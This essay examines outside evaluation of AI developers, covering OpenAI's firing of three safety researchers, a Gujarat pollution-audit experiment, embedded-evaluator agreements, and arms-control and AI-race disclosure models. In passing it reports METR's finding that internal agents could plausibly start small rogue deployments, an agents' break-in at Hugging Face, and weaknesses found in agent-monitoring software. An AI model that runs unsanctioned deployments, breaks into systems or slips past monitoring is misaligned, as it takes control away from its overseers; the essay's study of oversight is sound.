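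A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 concerned contact with invited evaluators more than leaks to the press. On 1 October the company said it had parted with three people who had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all posted publicly about the risks of AI. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

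Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns at the company, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

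OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces their note, in which they don't identify the information or the rule.

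Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited their handling of information as the reason. Contact with an outside evaluator was part of the dispute. But the public doesn't know what the researchers shared, whether a clear rule forbade it, or whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company may enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it.

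The effect on other staff depends on what they believe OpenAI's motive was. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account, and he is not a neutral witness, but employees can be afraid to speak without being sure of a reprisal. American pilots know in advance who may receive a report and what protection they will get. A developer could give its staff something similar by stating in writing which subjects they may discuss with an appointed evaluator, and by letting someone outside their management settle disputes.

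### What happened when Gujarat changed how auditors were paid

Auditors have their own reasons to keep quiet. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit regular reports from private auditors, who were supposed to measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

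Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half, chosen at random, moved to a new system for two years, while the others kept the old one. The new system made several changes together:

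- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the factory was emitting. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

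Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement probably didn't come from finding better auditors.

A separate survey found that factories under the new system also polluted less, with emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how widely factories differ). If factories' emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about 42nd out of 100, counting from the cleanest. The change is modest, but the evidence for it is stronger than any from the Toxics Release Inventory, because the experiment had a comparison group and the factories didn't supply the figures.

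The changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show exactly how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that honest information works without legal enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and emissions fell mainly at the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of these penalties. The trial does show how badly an audit can mislead when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for its regular audits.

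### METR's report on four companies

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, as it describes in *strengthening safety with external testing*. Most such tests cover one model shortly before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a broader scope. It covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents inside their own companies.

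METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

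The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve some of its reports.

METR is unusually frank about what it gave up in return. A company could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its information. It could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR would mention the removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

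These concessions matter less for the report's overall conclusion than for anyone who wants to pressure a particular company. A customer can't favour the most careful developer if the report avoids identifying it. The right to leave is also most useful to a company with something to hide. Suppose outsiders have a 70% chance of discovering Harrow's skipped test and being believed, which gave an expected loss of 112 in the earlier example. If Harrow could suppress half of those discoveries by leaving or redacting, the chance would fall to 35% and the expected loss to 56, and Harrow would again gain by skipping the test. Announcing at the start which companies had joined would remove much of this advantage, because readers would notice if one disappeared.

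A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and some of the findings went into the four-company report.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

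METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company received a 61-page report and later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they hadn't checked the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

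The pilot was probably more useful to OpenAI than to anyone outside. The company learned about faults and says it repaired them, which is a safety benefit. But readers of the summary have to trust OpenAI that the repairs worked, and they can't judge how serious the redactions were. A short second visit to repeat the tests would show whether the repairs worked, much as the engineers in Gujarat went back to repeat the auditors' measurements.

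### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations and also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. The tasks and terms differ considerably between the agreements.

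Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for working against the company's intentions, whether tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results and will test unfinished versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, however, its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not just because the information looks bad.

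METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a second, broader study of monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

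Transluce, a research lab that tests AI systems, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A longer follow-up with broader access is planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models as they compute, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

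That omission would matter a great deal at Harrow. Suppose assessors working under Apollo's terms hear from an engineer that the promised security test never ran. If she isn't on the approved list, they must involve Harrow before talking to her properly. They can't publish what she told them unless Harrow formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, and the records that would prove it may lie outside the agreed scope. They could still report that Harrow had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited their conclusions. Readers might become suspicious, but they wouldn't learn that Harrow had skipped the test.

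### What Anthropic has done about its own pledge

Altman's promise followed one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on 12 September that his company would embed evaluators. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards with access "comparable to an employee's". In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how a company builds and uses its models, talk directly to staff and check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Such an evaluator could catch Harrow's skipped test.

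But these are intentions so far. Anthropic said many details were still being worked out and no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators.

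The table compares the main terms. A dash means that the announcements and press reports discussed here leave the point open.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Redaction | Exit or duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Most capable internal models, with their reasoning; non-public information about AI use and monitoring | METR takes no fee | Public report without company approval | Companies may remove their own non-public information; METR notes this only if it judges it highly relevant | A company may leave silently before approving use of its information |
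| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | METR takes no fee; Redwood: — | Broad summary only | OpenAI may redact; evaluators can't independently disclose redactions | Three weeks |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | — | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings; Apollo may explain the effect | Four months |
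| METR at OpenAI, November | Models and records from one large training run | METR takes no fee | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information | First phase covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests, documents and approved researchers | — | Findings, except on internal-only models | Confidential information | Six weeks, then about eight more in 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers | Confidential information | — |
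| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | Still being worked out | Still being worked out | — |

### Why companies limit access, and what critics say

The companies mainly worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in October over whether company staff should watch embedded evaluators at work, and whether to bar those evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is reasonable, because a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor and nobody can make an evaluator forget it. But an employee may say less to an evaluator in front of a company escort, and an evaluator who can't work at two developers at once can't easily compare them.

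Trade secrets also overlap with evidence about risk. A description of how Harrow trained its model might help a rival and also explain why the model misbehaves. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so what evaluators can publish depends heavily on who decides what counts as confidential.

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed within days. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied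 seeking approval over full reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions, which is more than the summer pilot allowed.

A company can influence a report through edits as well as redactions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI removed non-public information from the evaluators' report on the Hugging Face break-in and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions had stayed the same. But readers may remember a report's emphasis better than its conclusions, and they wouldn't learn from a notice about redactions that the emphasis had changed.

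Critics of the November agreements object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI answered that there were no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

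Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The critics seem right that the terms fall well short of an employee's access. But METR and Apollo may still learn things about OpenAI's training that no outsider knew, which is better than nothing. Narrow questions are also sometimes easier to answer well. The strongest test of OpenAI's promise to deepen access will be whether the next agreements let assessors check its conduct as well as its models.

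### Who should choose and pay the assessors

Companies can also weaken an assessment by leaving too little time for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and an evaluator that complains too loudly may not get access to the next model.

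Refusing fees removes only part of this pressure. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them. NPR quotes METR as admitting that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

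Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays it and the two have a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day the two companies announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on evaluator independence. They said embedded evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail that condition. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR about a role that METR would fund itself.

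*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already proposed such a pool. Each large AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors, who would change companies after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a protected way of reporting interference. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

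This comes closer to the system that worked in Gujarat than any arrangement in the table, because the company neither chooses nor pays the assessor. It would still need re-checks. A second team could repeat a random sample of each assessor's tests, and developers would have to keep their records long enough for that team to use. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations have the skills, and some of them may have worked for a rival or own its shares.

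Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against a fixed limit, so an engineer could show that a reading was wrong. An AI assessor often has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and two honest assessors may disagree. Re-checks would work better for plain facts, such as when Harrow ran its security test and when its engineers first used the model. A pool wouldn't guarantee access to those facts either, because Harrow could pay its share every year and still refuse to show the assessor the dates.

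## Deciding how much to reveal, and to whom

Even if an assessor could see everything at Harrow, it wouldn't follow that everyone else should. Evidence about risk may contain trade secrets, which is why companies limit what evaluators can publish. A list of the break-ins that Harrow's model managed would help a bank judge the risk, but it might also help a criminal plan a break-in. A government with a secret AI project could use Harrow's methods to catch up. Harms like these, which come from spreading true information, are called information hazards.

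Whoever designs a disclosure arrangement has to weigh each fact's value to honest readers against its value to everyone else. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for about a century.

### Why a country may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that hostile countries rarely agree to limit their weapons because of what else inspectors would learn while checking for violations. Two countries could in principle agree on the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money they would spend on the race. Inspections could remove each country's fear that the other will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation for why such agreements are rare, but an inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

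In their model, one country might arm and the other watches it. Let τ (tau) be the chance that the watcher detects cheating in a given period. A deal needs τ to be high enough that cheating doesn't pay. If we ignore the discount for delay, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within the period, and k is what the programme costs. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if the deal had simply collapsed. S is the total benefit of having a deal, so it is also the most the watcher could offer as a reward for honesty. The cheat loses that reward if the watcher detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the weapons.

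Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 100, k is 5 and S is 25. The right-hand side is 15 and the left-hand side is 5 + 20τ, so τ must be at least 0.5. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

A security requirement also sets an upper limit on τ. The more inspections reveal, the better the watcher would do in a war, and at some point it would rather attack than keep its side of the bargain. If that happens when τ goes above 0.7, any level of inspection between 0.5 and 0.7 will support a deal. But if the inspected sites hold so many other secrets that the limit is 0.4, no level works, because every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating is too dangerous to accept. A bigger temptation to cheat can also rule out a deal. With G at 125, τ would have to be at least 0.75, which is above even the 0.7 limit.

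In the model, if inspectors learned nothing of military value, the two countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as needed.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq shows how badly things can go when no level of inspection satisfies both sides. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, citing recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, argue that he did so because he feared being overthrown. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping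 his domestic opponents. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

An actor that refuses inspection is not necessarily guilty. If Harrow won't let an assessor read its training records, it may have skipped the test, or it may only be worried about its trade secrets.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls. Armies and air forces were harder to count because a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to bombers. Limits on them would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low and it didn't want France to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

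In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to monitor each other's medium-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" of sites connected with the missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty the two countries eventually signed relied on narrower inspections. American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

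Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits these cases well, but they chose the cases, and it's hard to measure how dangerous an inspection would have been without looking at whether governments accepted it. The Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they decided that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucracy and incompetence, and the military risk may not have changed much. Domestic politics may therefore matter more than Coe and Vaynman allow.

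They suggest several ways to ease the trade-off, including better observation from outside and a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country has kept the agreement. Harrow could take an approach similar to the missile sensor's, with an assessor who confirms that the security test finished before engineers first used the model and publishes nothing else. But this works only for narrow questions, not for judging whether Harrow's safeguards are good enough.

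### When rivals know how close they are

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams that learn how capable their rivals are may take more risks, even if nobody copies or attacks anything.

Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

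If Harrow faces one rival, with µ at 2 and e at 1, and neither knows even its own capability, both take full precautions. Cutting its safety level to 0.9 would raise Harrow's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but one win in ten would then end in disaster, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.494.

If each team knows only its own capability, c, the formulas give a safety level of c/2. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak one takes more risks.

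If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose Harrow leads by 0.3. If it chose a safety level above 0.3, its rival could overtake it by taking very few precautions, and the rival has nothing to lose by trying. So Harrow chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Once its lead reaches 1, it can take full precautions.

| Harrow's capability | Rival's capability | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both are public |
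|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 10% | 70% |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% | 70% |
| Average over all possible pairs | | 33% | 42% |

Publishing teams' capabilities helps when the teams are far apart but does great harm when two strong teams are close together. In this example, it makes a disaster more likely on average. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard and conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing".

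But the result depends on the parameter values. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public, so openness is safer. With five teams instead of two (keeping µ at 2 and e at 1), the risk is 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. In that case, the number of teams matters much more than what they know about each other.

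Total ignorance isn't a realistic option, because developers now test their own models constantly. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to total ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The practical question now is whether developers should also know about each other's models.

### What changes if luck matters

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a probability:

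chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of winning is 57% if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and 99.8% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners improves a team's chances only slightly, so the team has less reason to do it.

This changes the conclusion about openness. Public information still has two opposing effects, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harmful effect is larger only when the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at an m of about 6. Below that, rivals who know each other's capabilities are safer than rivals who know only their own. (Knowing nothing at all is still at least as safe as knowing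 only your own.)

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the Americans saw how close their rival was and sped up a programme that had been drifting. They launched their own satellite four months later.

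These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, since almost any race has some feature that fits it. The missile story may instead show the danger of unverified boasts. That would be a reason for verification, but it would not help much in deciding how much an honest country should publish.

It's hard to say whether frontier AI is a decisive race in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when developers know which steps lead to success, for instance because the new technology is a version of an old one. If companies can predict fairly well what they will gain from more computing power, that suggests m is high and publishing capabilities is more dangerous. But if progress depends on unexpected discoveries, m may be low.

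Neither model covers the case where information lets a laggard catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model that does. In it, a laggard that is moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In those conditions, a leaked training method could do more harm than a published test score, because it could help the laggard catch up and become a second risky user.

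In the race models, teams learn about each other's capabilities but never see whether a rival is taking precautions, which is the information a safety assessor would most like to publish. The teams therefore can't promise each other to be careful and then check that the promise was kept. If Harrow and its rival are in an assurance problem, where each would test if it knew the other did, proof of testing could make both safer. The models are therefore no reason to keep the date of Harrow's security test secret.

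### The case for publishing what AI can do

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argues that publishing information about capabilities is worth the risk of speeding up AI. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and detailed descriptions of what AI agents could and couldn't do, even if that revealed small improvements in how to build the agents.

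His main reason is that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is harmless won't spend much to protect it from theft. It may also assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust test results it shouldn't. Governments seem to respond to dangerous capabilities more than to anything else, so they are likely to act late if they learn about those capabilities late.

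Christiano accepts that good results could attract investment, but he thinks publishing them does less harm than it seems to. AI researchers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders. He also thinks faster progress now partly slows progress later, because companies run out of easy improvements. He guesses that bringing progress forward by a day, through better AI agents, would give back about half a day later, and he thinks a day of safety research will be worth roughly twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those figures, the half day regained is worth as much as the day lost (0.5 × 2 = 1), so there is no net loss. But he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days regained, and at 0.2 the world would still lose the equivalent of 0.6 days.

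Overall, his "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He also says that the essay isn't a complete or convincing argument for his view, and that he supported the evaluation team from the beginning because he already believed in this kind of work.

I would put more weight on his point about who learns something new. A rival can react to a disclosure only if it didn't already know what was disclosed. If Harrow's competitors already know roughly what its models can do, and the public doesn't, publishing helps the public without changing the race much. This probably applies best to models that companies use only internally, since anyone can test a released one.

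### Secret development and who gets to check it

Daniel Kokotajlo used to worry that openness would make the race worse, but he has changed his mind. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to hide AGI for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention.

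If they do, perhaps a few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether the system is safe. An even smaller group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably get something important wrong, and that even if they didn't, they would have enormous power over everyone else. He compares this with the American project to build the atomic bomb, which kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy about AI may similarly keep the public uninformed without stopping China from finding out.

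His proposal calls for only partial disclosure. Companies would post their internal test scores once their models passed certain thresholds. They would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models they run internally, under heavy monitoring. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and let their staff criticise it openly. The models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret.

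Readers of the essay objected that disclosure could tell American companies a lot about one another, since they probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. It might show them which lines of research work and help them raise money. They could also train their own models on the answers that outside researchers obtained. One reply was that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening. Another was that a bigger lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful. Nobody has good evidence on whether the leader would do so.

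### Four options for research under a US–China deal

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation released Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. Each government would have to see enough of the other's computing to check that it was keeping the deal. The plan compares four ways of handling everything else. The plan's percentages are rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress (better methods for building AI) would leak to outsiders.

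| Option | What may leave the research data centres | Who can check the research | Guessed leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, reports that both governments approve, and the researchers themselves | Auditors inside; readers of the redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only | Auditors who live on site and can't send information out | 14% |
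| Shutdown | Nothing, because research that needs large amounts of computing stops | Inspectors confirm that it has stopped | No new progress to leak |

The organisation prefers total research transparency. Under this option, companies would train models in research data centres and serve most customers from separate ones. A closed database in the research centres would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details, and no person could read it directly. A second database would hold the code, the instructions given to AI models and their written reasoning. Members of the public could request anything in it, and whatever they received would also go into a public database. They could also pay to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

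The plan would limit outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second and auction the capacity, to stop anyone from smuggling out the model's weights. Sending out a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days, even if the thief bought all the capacity, and everything sent would be open to inspection. But the limit would do almost nothing to protect the ideas behind the model, because a 50-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only a twentieth of a second to send.

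The plan accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a bigger danger than secret projects. It also argues that sharing would reduce the pressure to race. Many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. But a company might switch to a more efficient form that nobody can read if it feared a rival would do so first. If rivals could see each other's research, none would need to switch as a precaution, and a company that did switch couldn't keep the advantage to itself.

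That is plausible for methods, but companies would still compete over computing power. The race models are also inconclusive. Sharing methods would narrow the gap between rivals, which is dangerous in those models, but it would also reduce what a company gains by getting ahead.

The organisation calls its leakage figures very rough and says its members aren't security experts. The figures also don't cover how quickly methods would leak, and a method that gets out after two years does less damage than one that gets out in a week. The argument for full openness depends heavily on the estimate that 47% of progress would leak even with filtering, because publishing the rest then adds only 20 percentage points. If better security could cut leakage under filtering to 20%, full openness would more than triple it.

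### Cotra's support, and the objections

Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's assessment of four AI companies, supports total research transparency in principle. In Planned Obsolescence, she explains that METR had to show in advance how each fact it wanted to publish related to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. METR could ask about dangers it had already thought of, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process and then follow up on anything that sounded odd. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss all the answers. Once the companies had finished their redactions, METR could talk to more people, and those people raised many points that the small group had missed.

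She also thinks openness would make rules easier to enforce. Researchers at rival companies could spot a violation and would have a strong incentive to report it. Regulators wouldn't need to anticipate every loophole, because outsiders could complain about conduct that broke the spirit of the rules.

But she doubts it will happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She still believes anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

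Another problem, noted in the plan itself, is that a company that must publish every experiment may avoid the ones that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its model lies. This seems to me the most serious objection to full openness, because it would leave outsiders with less of the information they most need. American pilots report their mistakes partly because NASA removes their names from the reports. A rule could require companies to run certain tests, but it couldn't easily make researchers curious about problems that nobody had listed.

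Secret projects are another worry, because everyone who obeyed the deal would be giving their research to anyone who didn't. The plan would address this by limiting how many new methods researchers discover, so openness would depend on the two governments also enforcing a slowdown. Without a slowdown, publishing everything could do more harm than good.

### The public, a group of experts or the government alone

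Telling only the government is the easiest way to protect secrets. Officials can demand answers, punish lies and act on what they learn. California and New York chose roughly this approach for their confidential summaries of risks from internal use. But officials often lack the expertise to judge what they read, and the people best able to explain it may work for the company. Kokotajlo also fears that a president who knew about a secret project might see it as an advantage to protect, and treat anyone who exposed it as a traitor. And if the government is a foreign rival, as in Iraq, it may be the audience most likely to misuse the information.

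A limited group of experts can bring more knowledge and some independence. It might include academics, non-profit assessors and researchers from competing companies. Competitors know where to look and have a motive to expose Harrow's mistakes, but they might also copy its methods, and they share its interest in avoiding rules for the entire industry. A lot depends on who picks the group. METR's experience suggests that the group should be large enough for members to argue with one another.

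The public is the only audience that nobody has to select. Publishing information lets outsiders find errors that the official experts missed, lets courts use it as evidence, and lets customers learn that other customers know it too. But publication is permanent, whereas a government can at least remove an untrustworthy expert from a panel.

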